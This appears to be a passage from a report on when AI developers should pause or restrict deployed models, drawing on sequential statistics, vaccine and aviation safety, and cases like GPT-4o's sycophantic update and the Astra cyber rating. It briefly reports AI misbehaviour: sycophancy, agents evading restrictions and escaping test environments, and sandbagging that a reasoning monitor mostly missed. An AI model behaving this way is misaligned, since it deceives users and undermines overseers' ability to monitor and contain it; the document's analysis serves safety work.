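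The mathematician Abraham Wald published a better method in 1945, originally for quality control in manufacturing. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the data as it arrives. The company has to specify both in advance, for example that the rate is still 5 a week or that it has risen to 10. Each week, it calculates how many times more probable that week's count is under the second explanation than under the first. It multiplies this ratio by the ratios from earlier weeks and stops when the product crosses a limit.

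For a weekly count of x, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities simplifies to 2ˣe⁻⁵. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling, the upper limit is (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18 and the lower limit is 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.105. Above 18, the company concludes that the rate has doubled. Below 0.105, it concludes that the rate is normal, and in between it waits another week.

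Suppose there are 9 incidents in the first week and 11 in the second. Nine incidents are about 3.4 times as probable at a rate of 10 as at a rate of 5. This is below the limit of 18, so the company keeps watching. Eleven incidents are about 13.8 times as probable at the higher rate. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 48, which exceeds the limit, so the test raises an alarm in the second week.

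The simple alarm at 11 would also have fired that week. If the second count were 10 instead, the simple alarm would stay silent, but Wald's test would still raise the alarm because the product would be about 24. A count of 11 in the first week would set off the simple alarm but not Wald's test, because the ratio of 13.8 is below the limit.

Wald's test ends with a verdict, but a company has to keep monitoring. It can restart the test after each "normal" verdict, but every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which is better suited to detecting a change at an unknown time. In effect, it keeps the product from falling below 1. Without that floor, quiet months could build up so much evidence of normality that a sudden rise would take a long time to outweigh it.

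A more awkward weakness is that the company must choose the rate it tests for. Suppose the true rate rises from 5 to 7, but the company is testing for a rate of 10. A week with 7 incidents then has a ratio of 0.86, which counts slightly in favour of "normal", and the test will usually end in a finding that nothing is wrong. If the company had tested for a rate of 7, the same week would have had a ratio of 1.43 and counted towards an alarm.

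### Repeated checks in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on these problems for decades because they often have to decide whether to stop a trial early. The more often they look at the results, the more likely they are to see a striking difference by chance alone. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that if two treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The chance of at least one false finding rises to 14% with 5 looks at the accumulating data, 19% with 10, and 37% with 100.

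The remedy is to apply a stricter standard at each look at the data. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, Pocock required a significance level of 0.0158 at each of 5 looks, or 0.0106 at each of 10. He illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the last of five looks, the difference between them was significant at the ordinary 5% level but did not meet the stricter standard, so he called it interesting but inconclusive. He also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 22 of the 38 for which he got an answer had no stopping rule.

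Researchers can also set much stricter limits for early looks than for later ones. *To continue or not to continue?*, the protocol of a trial on stopping antipsychotic drugs, sets limits of 0.0021 at the first look, 0.0105 at the second and 0.025 at the end. Strict early limits protect a trial from extreme results based on few patients. An AI company might want looser limits early on, since it knows least about a model in the first weeks after release and may prefer a false alarm then to a missed problem.

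If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the company can limit the total chance of a false alarm and decide in advance how to divide it among the checks. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that researchers can change the number and timing of their checks during a trial, as long as they fixed the rule for dividing the total beforehand. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that look up documents before they answer. It calculates that if each new check carries its own 5% chance of error, an error at some point becomes almost certain, while dividing one fixed total across all the checks keeps the overall chance under control.

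The invented company can do this with its weekly counts. If it wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it can allow about a 0.1% chance each week, which means raising the alarm threshold from 11 to 14. But it would then take an average of 7.4 weeks to notice a doubling of the underlying rate. The 5% limit used in clinical trials is a convention for protecting scientific conclusions, and it may be far too strict for a company that can switch a feature off and turn it back on the next day.

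Vaccine monitoring is closer to the company's situation because it starts after a product is in wide use. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink connects government researchers with the records of several large health plans. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how its researchers adopted Wald's test for weekly checks and soon ran into the weakness described above. When they tested a new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, the two tests gave contradictory results on the same data. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed a version called maxSPRT, which uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. Researchers no longer specify an increase and set only the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the maximum length of monitoring.

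Better statistical methods did not protect the researchers from errors caused by changes in record-keeping. In an early trial run, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the older one, which contradicted the studies done before its approval. This was probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the same years. Once the researchers corrected for that trend, the newer vaccine looked safer, as expected. A company that improves its incident detection in the same month that it releases a model will have similar trouble telling whether a rise in recorded incidents comes from the model or from better detection.

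*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively applied a version of maxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people, as if checking them monthly since early 2021. The test found signals for two known side effects, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), before the Korean regulator acted on either. As a check, the study also tested for a bowel condition that nobody thinks the vaccines cause, and found no signal. An AI company could do the same by tracking complaints that its model update cannot have affected, such as billing errors. If those rise along with incident reports, people are probably just complaining more.

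Vaccine monitoring still produces false signals. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) mentions a shingles vaccine that at first seemed to increase the risk of a rare nerve disorder fivefold, but the effect disappeared with further data. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded that some false signals were preventable but others were unavoidable in any such system.

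Late data cause another problem, because most of these methods assume that the data from earlier checks will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. But a customer may discover in March that the assistant deleted her files in January. Some vaccine researchers wait 12 weeks for records to fill in, but an AI company can rarely wait that long. Jeong and colleagues instead used past delays to estimate how many cases had not yet appeared, and adjusted the expected number. A company with good records of its own reporting delays could do the same.

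### Weighing the cost of a pause

None of these methods determines how many false alarms the company should accept. To decide that, the company has to compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such choices.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a pause, and L the harm that the pause would avoid if the danger is real. A pause costs C whether or not the danger is real, and carrying on has an expected loss of p × L. The company should therefore pause when p is greater than C ÷ L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution against bad weather that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. It is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

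Suppose that switching off the assistant's file editing for two days costs the company and its customers $2 million, and that it avoids $50 million of damage if the rate of destroyed data has really doubled. The company should then pause if the probability of a real doubling is above 4%.

To get this probability from Wald's ratio, the company also has to estimate how likely a doubling was in the first place. A ratio of 48 means only that the counts are 48 times as probable if the rate has doubled. Suppose the company puts the chance of a doubling at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. After the first week's 9 incidents, the odds become 3.4 to 99, a probability of about 3.4%, which is just below the threshold. After the second week they are about 48 to 99, or 32%, and the company should clearly pause.

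The probability passes 4% once Wald's ratio passes about 4, so the limit of 18 was too high for a danger of this size. If the pause avoided only $10 million of damage, the threshold would be 20%, and the company should wait until the ratio passed about 25.

The rule also explains why different actions need different thresholds. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being right cannot justify closing the whole service to prevent one piece of malware, but it may easily justify holding up one conversation for a second check. Similarly, OpenAI's monitoring for businesses that build on its models can stop a single conversation, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that there is no general way to resume it. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may already be complete when the stop comes. This lowers L in the rule, because a late stop avoids less harm.

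Under a simple rule, the company pauses the model when p, the probability that the problem is real, exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of pausing and L is the loss from leaving the model running if the problem is real. Both C and L are hard to estimate. C should include harm to people who depend on the service, and L should include harm to people who have never used it. If C is $2 million and the company is unsure whether L is $20 million or $200 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 1%. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. If one more day would settle whether the problem is real and little can go wrong in that day, the company may do better to wait even when p is above the threshold.

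### When counting fails

Counting cases works for destroyed files because the company can learn from the first few and still prevent most of the damage. It fails when the first case could be catastrophic. Jones and colleagues likewise note that a single failure can be too many for some high-stakes risks.

A record without any catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Dividing 3 by the number of years without a catastrophe gives a rough upper limit on the annual risk, so a single such year is compatible with almost any risk. To show by counting alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

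*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Proving this directly would require about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, but engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. Nobody yet has an equivalent list of parts and failure rates for a large AI model.

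However, a single event can be very strong evidence by Wald's arithmetic. Suppose the company has claimed that its filters would let a usable recipe for a biological weapon through at most once in 10,000 weeks, and the alternative is a flaw that lets one through about every 20 weeks. If a recipe gets through this week, that event is about 500 times as probable under the flaw as under the company's claim, far above the limit of 18. Waiting for a second case out of statistical caution would be a mistake. Jeong and colleagues required at least two cases before declaring a signal, which makes sense for vaccines because a patient can fall ill by coincidence in the week after an injection, but a working recipe is unlikely to be a coincidence.

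The cost rule becomes difficult to apply at this scale. If a pause costs $20 million and would avoid $100 billion of harm, the company should pause when the probability of danger is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, but no one can reliably tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. Following the rule literally could also keep the service closed permanently. If 0.9% of alerts about biological weapons were correct and one in ten of those would lead to the catastrophe without a pause, every alert would be above the threshold.

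The company can avoid this problem by looking for cheaper actions that prevent most of the same harm. Suspending one account and having a specialist read the conversation within the hour might cost a few hundred dollars. If the specialist confirms that the assistant gave real help, the probability of danger is no longer tiny, and restricting the whole subject is an easy decision. The threshold for that restriction is then a single confirmed event, so the company doesn't need to estimate a probability as small as 1 in 5,000, which it can't measure reliably. It still needs to act on near misses, such as a recipe that was complete apart from one step.

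### Numbers and written descriptions

A threshold can be a number, such as 11 incidents in a week, or a written description of an event that the company will not accept even once. A number has the advantage that people can check it. Once a company has set an alarm at 11 incidents, a manager who sees 12 has to argue openly for ignoring the alarm.

Numeric thresholds also allow systems to act without waiting for a person. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* describes how businesses that run models on Amazon's cloud service can automatically return to the previous version during an update. In one example, the trigger is a response time above a tenth of a second in two consecutive five-minute periods. A numeric trigger works well here because slow responses are common, easy to measure and fairly harmless, and the old version is ready to take over. However, a safety team should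 not copy the example's setting that treats missing data as a sign that all is well.

For severe harms, the threshold would ideally be set on the risk itself, as a maximum probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that such a threshold makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, and that it allows consistent standards for different dangers. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

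Koessler and colleagues' main objection to relying on risk thresholds for decisions is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company that wants to keep its model running also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and outsiders may find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for a release decision, but an incident also calls for a threshold that does not depend on test scores.

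Some developers measure risk against a baseline, which makes a numerical limit harder to interpret. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance. If the baseline is what other companies' models can already do, a model can stay under the same limit while the total danger grows, as long as competing models also become more dangerous.

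Written descriptions avoid these estimates and can cover an event that has never happened before, but people can disagree about what the words mean, as they could with OpenAI's "reasonable evidence" or California's "loss of control". Specific wording leaves less room for disagreement. "The assistant gains access to a computer that neither its user nor the company has permission to use" is easier to apply than "the assistant causes a serious security incident", because staff can confirm the access from the logs and don't have to agree on what counts as "serious".

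A team can evade a numerical threshold in less obvious ways. If it has confirmed 10 incidents by Friday afternoon, it may find reasons to treat the next complaint as a duplicate, or leave it until Monday. The people who confirm incidents should therefore not be the people who would have to explain a pause. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trial protocols, offers a model. It asks researchers to explain in advance when they will look at interim results, what would lead them to stop, who may see the results and who makes the final decision.

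## Acting on ambiguous early warnings

The decision is easy when there is a confirmed recipe for a weapon, but staff more often have to act on much weaker evidence, such as a jump in a test score or an expert's suspicion that something is wrong with the model, even if the expert can't say why. This evidence doesn't reach the threshold, but nobody can show that the model is safe. Getting better evidence may take days or months, and the company has to decide whether to keep the model running in the meantime.

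Suppose a company's assistant answers health questions for 2 million people a day. On Monday, two doctors separately report patients who stopped taking a blood thinner after talking to it. The company estimates a 10% chance that the assistant has a real fault, in which case about 50 people a day are getting the same bad advice. It will take four days to confirm whether the fault exists.

### Four possible responses

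The company could reasonably wait for more reports if the harm were small and victims complained quickly. Waiting takes no effort at first, and because most warnings of this kind are false alarms, engineers who chase all of them have less time for the real ones. But a patient who stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke weeks later, and hospital staff may never ask about a chatbot. If the fault is real and the third report takes three weeks to arrive, about 1,050 people will have had the advice by then.

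The company could investigate while keeping the assistant in full service. This avoids disrupting users and lets engineers watch for the suspected fault in live conversations. But over four days, a real fault would give 200 people bad advice. With a 10% chance that the fault is real, the expected number is about 20. The investigation also needs a deadline, because without one the company could easily end up just waiting.

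Or the company could restrict the assistant while it investigates, by sending all questions about medication to a pharmacist for four days. This protects users while the company knows least. But the company estimates a 90% chance that the restriction is unnecessary, and some people who lose good advice about their medicines may also be harmed. Under the cost rule, the restriction is worthwhile if its cost is less than a tenth of the harm it would avoid if the problem is real.

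The strictest choice is to treat the threshold as crossed until someone rules it out. A company that promised only to restrict the assistant during an investigation can restore it if the findings are inconclusive, while one that treats the threshold as crossed has to keep the restriction. The stricter rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the logs and the engineers, and also the most to gain from resuming. But proving the absence of a fault can be very hard, so a temporary restriction may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

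### GPT-4o: the testers' doubts and the users' approval

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI overrode a weak warning when it launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company's own tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

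OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update were the testers' impressions, and it went ahead with the release. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, and the partial fix was a good idea because a full rollback takes time.

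OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The good user metrics were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests also counted those ratings. A flattering model would do well on such a test, so a good result could not rule out flattery. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not come from user ratings.

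Holding back the update would also have done little harm, since users would have kept a version that already worked. But one correct warning doesn't show that testers' doubts are reliable. Experts may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. If testers object to half of all updates and are right about one in fifty of those, blocking every update they object to would be a poor rule. A company can measure how often testers are right by recording their doubts before each launch and checking a month later which ones were justified.

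OpenAI promised to block future launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It did not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic made the opposite choice in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a new model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards unless the company had shown that it was far enough below the threshold for helping novices make weapons of mass destruction.

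*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections not to need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tasks, including tests about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, but Anthropic released it under ASL-3 protections while it continued to study whether they were necessary.

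The classifiers blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions, and Anthropic expected computing costs to rise only moderately. Most customers would hardly have noticed the precaution, so Anthropic would have lost little if the model had turned out to be harmless. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

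Anthropic could act on weak evidence partly because it had prepared. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the tests required it. A company that starts building classifiers only after a worrying test result has to either delay the release for a long time or release the model unprotected.

Anthropic kept the option of returning to the weaker safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But the evidence was still too unclear to settle such questions in February 2026, when Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A large trial it had supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful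 models are available by the time they finish.

The precaution therefore stayed in place after there was no longer a realistic chance of answering the question about the model that had prompted it. It was probably still the right decision, because the safeguards were manageable and later models were more capable. But Anthropic would have been wrong to expect a few more months of testing to settle the question.

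### Astra: a warning that proved correct

OpenAI faced a similar question about hacking in August 2026, and this time the answer came within weeks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from a few days of tests and experts' opinions.

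The company immediately isolated Astra's test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. (OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.) Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

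OpenAI then needed more reliable evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. The company built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all disclosed too recently to be in Astra's training data. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

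Twenty-five days after the first announcement, on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. Other users got a model that refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

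If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before tightening security, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for almost four more weeks. What the company knew on August 7 justified acting early, and would have justified it even if the new test had shown that Astra's perfect score came from memory.

It is less clear whether the slowdown came early enough. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin also notes that OpenAI's agents had already escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the escapes were a warning about the containment Astra would need.

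The Critical rating also had less effect than its name suggests. It determined which safeguards Astra needed, but OpenAI itself decided whether those safeguards were sufficient for release. In the announcement that confirmed the rating, the company judged that they already were.

### Six blood clots

Anthropic and OpenAI took these precautions before any customer depended on the models. Medical regulators often have to decide about a product that millions of people are already using.

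On April 13, 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) attributed the pause to six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses, or less than one case per million doses.

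The six cases were still a strong signal because they were so alike. All the patients were women between 18 and 48 who had clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection. Six more ordinary clots would not have stood out in a national total, because ordinary clots are so common. An AI company that receives six complaints should similarly check how alike they are before it dismisses the number as small.

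The pause was also useful right away. Doctors usually treat clots with the drug heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. The Hospitalist reported that the agencies wanted to alert the public and give doctors time to learn about the condition. Even if the vaccine later returned unchanged, the warning could keep doctors from giving heparin to later patients with the condition.

Pausing the vaccine also carried risks, because people were still dying of COVID-19 and a pause could make the public distrust vaccines in general. But Americans could get two other vaccines, which reduced the harm a pause could do, much as having an older model to take over reduces the harm of suspending a model. The CDC met the day after the pause began but made no decision about the vaccine, and it scheduled another meeting for April 23, according to an update to the FDA's statement (2021). The agencies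 lifted the pause that day and added a warning about the clots.

### The Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying despite what looks like much stronger evidence of danger. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

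The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a risk analysis that the FAA prepared on December 3. The FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The committee gives that lifetime as 30 years and Good Morning America as about 45, so the estimate implied a crash every two or three years. The FAA expected the correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On March 10, 2019, a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

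The estimate may have seemed tolerable because it covered a much larger fleet and a much longer period than the FAA had to worry about before July. It assumed 4,800 aircraft, so 15 crashes over 30 years would be about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to roughly 200 aircraft-years, which gives about a 2% chance of another crash before the correction.

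But that figure depended on the assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If 1 in 10 failed, the chance of a crash before July would be close to 20%. Boeing had some evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react, compared with about four seconds in FAA guidance. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

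The reminder to pilots was meant to make the aircraft safe enough in the meantime, but it relied on pilots reacting in time, which was the step most in doubt. An AI company would make the same mistake if it worried that users were approving an agent's actions without reading them, and responded by asking them to read more carefully.

A later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general was less critical of the FAA, finding that the agency's steps after the crashes were consistent with its overall process for assessing risk, HSToday reported. After the second crash, officials delayed the grounding to get more detailed data and did not override internal recommendations, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. During that delay, an engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but the agency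 did not complete the analysis because it lacked detailed flight data (Airlinerwatch, 2023). The aircraft was grounded three days after the second crash.

The inspector general's finding makes the case more worrying because the officials had followed the rules, so the FAA could not have fixed the problem by enforcing them. Their process allowed the aircraft to keep flying while important data were missing. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, the missing data would have counted against letting the aircraft fly.

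### How harmless warnings come to seem normal

In February 2019, less than a month before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety told two members of Congress that the first crash was a "one-off". People often explain away a single warning like this. If the same warning recurs without a disaster, they may stop thinking it needs an explanation.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept the damage, until they regarded it as an ordinary part of flying even though it was outside the original design.

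The process is hard to resist because a harmless outcome is evidence of safety, but people give it too much weight. Suppose one kind of alert about an AI agent leads to serious harm 1 time in 20. There is a 60% chance that the first ten alerts will all be harmless. Most engineers will probably have stopped opening the logs by the tenth, even though ten harmless alerts in a row are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 26%.

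Repeatedly documenting a warning can also make it seem normal. Boeing mentioned its pilot's slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee, but its engineers never found a way to remove the danger. Someone reading the sixth document could easily assume that a colleague had dealt with the problem after the first. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing listed several gaps in its analysis of MCAS and concluded that none of them broke the rules. It was focusing on whether it had followed the process, even though a crash had just cast doubt on the process itself.

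AI developers risk falling into the same habit because their systems produce so many warnings. An agent tries to get around a restriction, a monitor stops it, and the team records a success for the monitor. After 50 such records, the attempts look routine. But each attempt also shows that the model will try to get around restrictions, and it may next do so where the monitor isn't running.

A company can make this less likely by requiring a short written reason whenever someone dismisses a warning, and by counting dismissals of the same kind. If staff dismiss ten alerts because "the sandbox would have contained it", someone outside the team should test whether the sandbox would have. The company should also record how far each attempt got before it failed, so that it can see whether successive attempts are getting further or all stopping at the first barrier.

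### Do "cannot rule out" rules lose their force?

A rule that treats a threshold as crossed until someone shows otherwise is a good defence against this habit, because a lack of harm is not enough to lift the precaution. The obvious objection is that the rule will apply to almost everything. If every new model gets the same warning, people will ignore it and become complacent, which the rule was meant to prevent.

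OpenAI's ratings for biology give the objection some support. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who said releasing it without the corresponding safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The next month, OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5. More than a year later, it treated Astra as High, again as a precaution.

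Ruling a capability out is also getting harder. In OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model scored above the level that suggests a High rating on three of the four biology tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. Astra also refused many of the questions. On one test it scored 63%, below the 80% mark, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in case the model could have answered them, which raised the score to 90%. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means refusing more of the dangerous questions can move a model closer to a higher risk rating.

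A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may not mean that a model lacks that knowledge. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on such a test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. This doesn't show that Astra would do the same without being told to, but it does make a low score a weaker reason for lifting a precaution.

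A rule that applies to every model can't be used to identify which models are more dangerous. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, so its new rating may have reflected greater caution at OpenAI more than greater ability in the model. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it wanted other companies and governments to act. A company that doesn't know whether expensive safeguards are needed will have difficulty persuading competitors to adopt them.

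However, a precaution applied to every model can still protect people, even if it no longer works as a warning. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for giving the agent a High rating without definitive proof. The rating brought expert review of suspicious requests and stricter blocking, which work just as well however many models receive them.

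The rules have also been more selective than the objection implies. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was not close to the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including Sol, High in cybersecurity, and Astra was the first it could not rate below Critical. In biology, Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level. A rule that every new model triggers at one level can therefore still distinguish between models at the next level.

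More seriously, a company may apply the rule on paper but do little in practice. *ChatGPT Agent* criticised the security standard that comes with a High rating as too vague for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had met it. If a company can satisfy a precaution just by declaring that it has, it can apply the rule to every model without doing any extra work.

If a company has applied precautionary safeguards to every new model for a year, it should make them standard, publish what they are, and use a harder test to decide when a model needs more. OpenAI is considering retiring the two biology tests for the High level that may have become too easy. For each new precaution, the company should also set a date by which someone must either produce the evidence to lift it or explain why it continues.

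Adding safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability works only while those safeguards are feasible. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 at what it called reasonable cost, but it warned that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. At those levels, a company that cannot rule out the capability might have to withhold the model, perhaps for years, on evidence that might never become clear. The company then has a strong reason to change the rule before it applies. Anthropic gave both the ambiguity of its tests and the difficulty of the higher safeguards as reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

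## Who can stop a model, what they can do, and when it returns

Once a company decides to act on a warning, someone needs the authority to choose an action and take it. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the largest decisions for their most senior people, which works well for a release planned for months. But if an agent starts deleting customers' files at two in the morning, the company also needs an engineer on duty who can act alone, or a system that stops the agent automatically.

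### The available actions

The table lists the actions a developer can take with a hosted model, from mildest to strongest. The speeds are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared each action beforehand.

| Action | Speed | Ease of reversal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Minutes | Easy | Many people will ignore it |
| Rate limit | Minutes | Easy | Slows heavy users with legitimate work |
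| Stricter filter | Minutes to tighten an old one, days to train a new one | Easy | Refuses harmless requests |
| Blocked tool | Minutes | Easy | Breaks all work that needs the tool |
| Vetted access only | Minutes to close, weeks to vet applicants | Easy | Shuts out honest users who lack credentials |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Easy if the newer version is still available | Brings back the old version's faults and may break customers' software |
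| Withdrawal | Seconds to hours | Technically easy, though customers may have left | Everyone loses the service |

Withdrawing a model is the strongest action a company can take, and it can be one of the fastest. Anthropic withdrew two models in one evening in June 2026, while OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. To withdraw a model, the company only has to refuse requests, but to roll one back it has to load another model onto its machines and move users across. In an emergency, it can therefore switch a model off first and move to a milder measure, such as a rollback, when that is ready.

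After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume.

The right action also depends on the danger. A rate limit can halve the output of a spam campaign, but it won't stop a person who needs only one recipe for a pathogen. Restricting access to vetted users works best if the company already has a vetting programme. OpenAI has two, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A company without such a programme would cut off its most responsible users for weeks while it checked their applications.

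All but the mildest of these actions can hurt people who depend on the model. Suppose 400 clinics use a model to translate between doctors and patients. If the developer withdraws it at noon on a weekday, some patients won't be able to describe their symptoms. The developer should therefore know in advance which customers depend on the model in this way and have a substitute ready. Some users are also attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

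Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage too. If it has moved half of a firm's records to a new database, an immediate stop may leave both databases unusable. But letting a misbehaving agent finish gives it more time to do harm. Developers can reduce the problem by making agents save their work regularly, at points where a person could take over.

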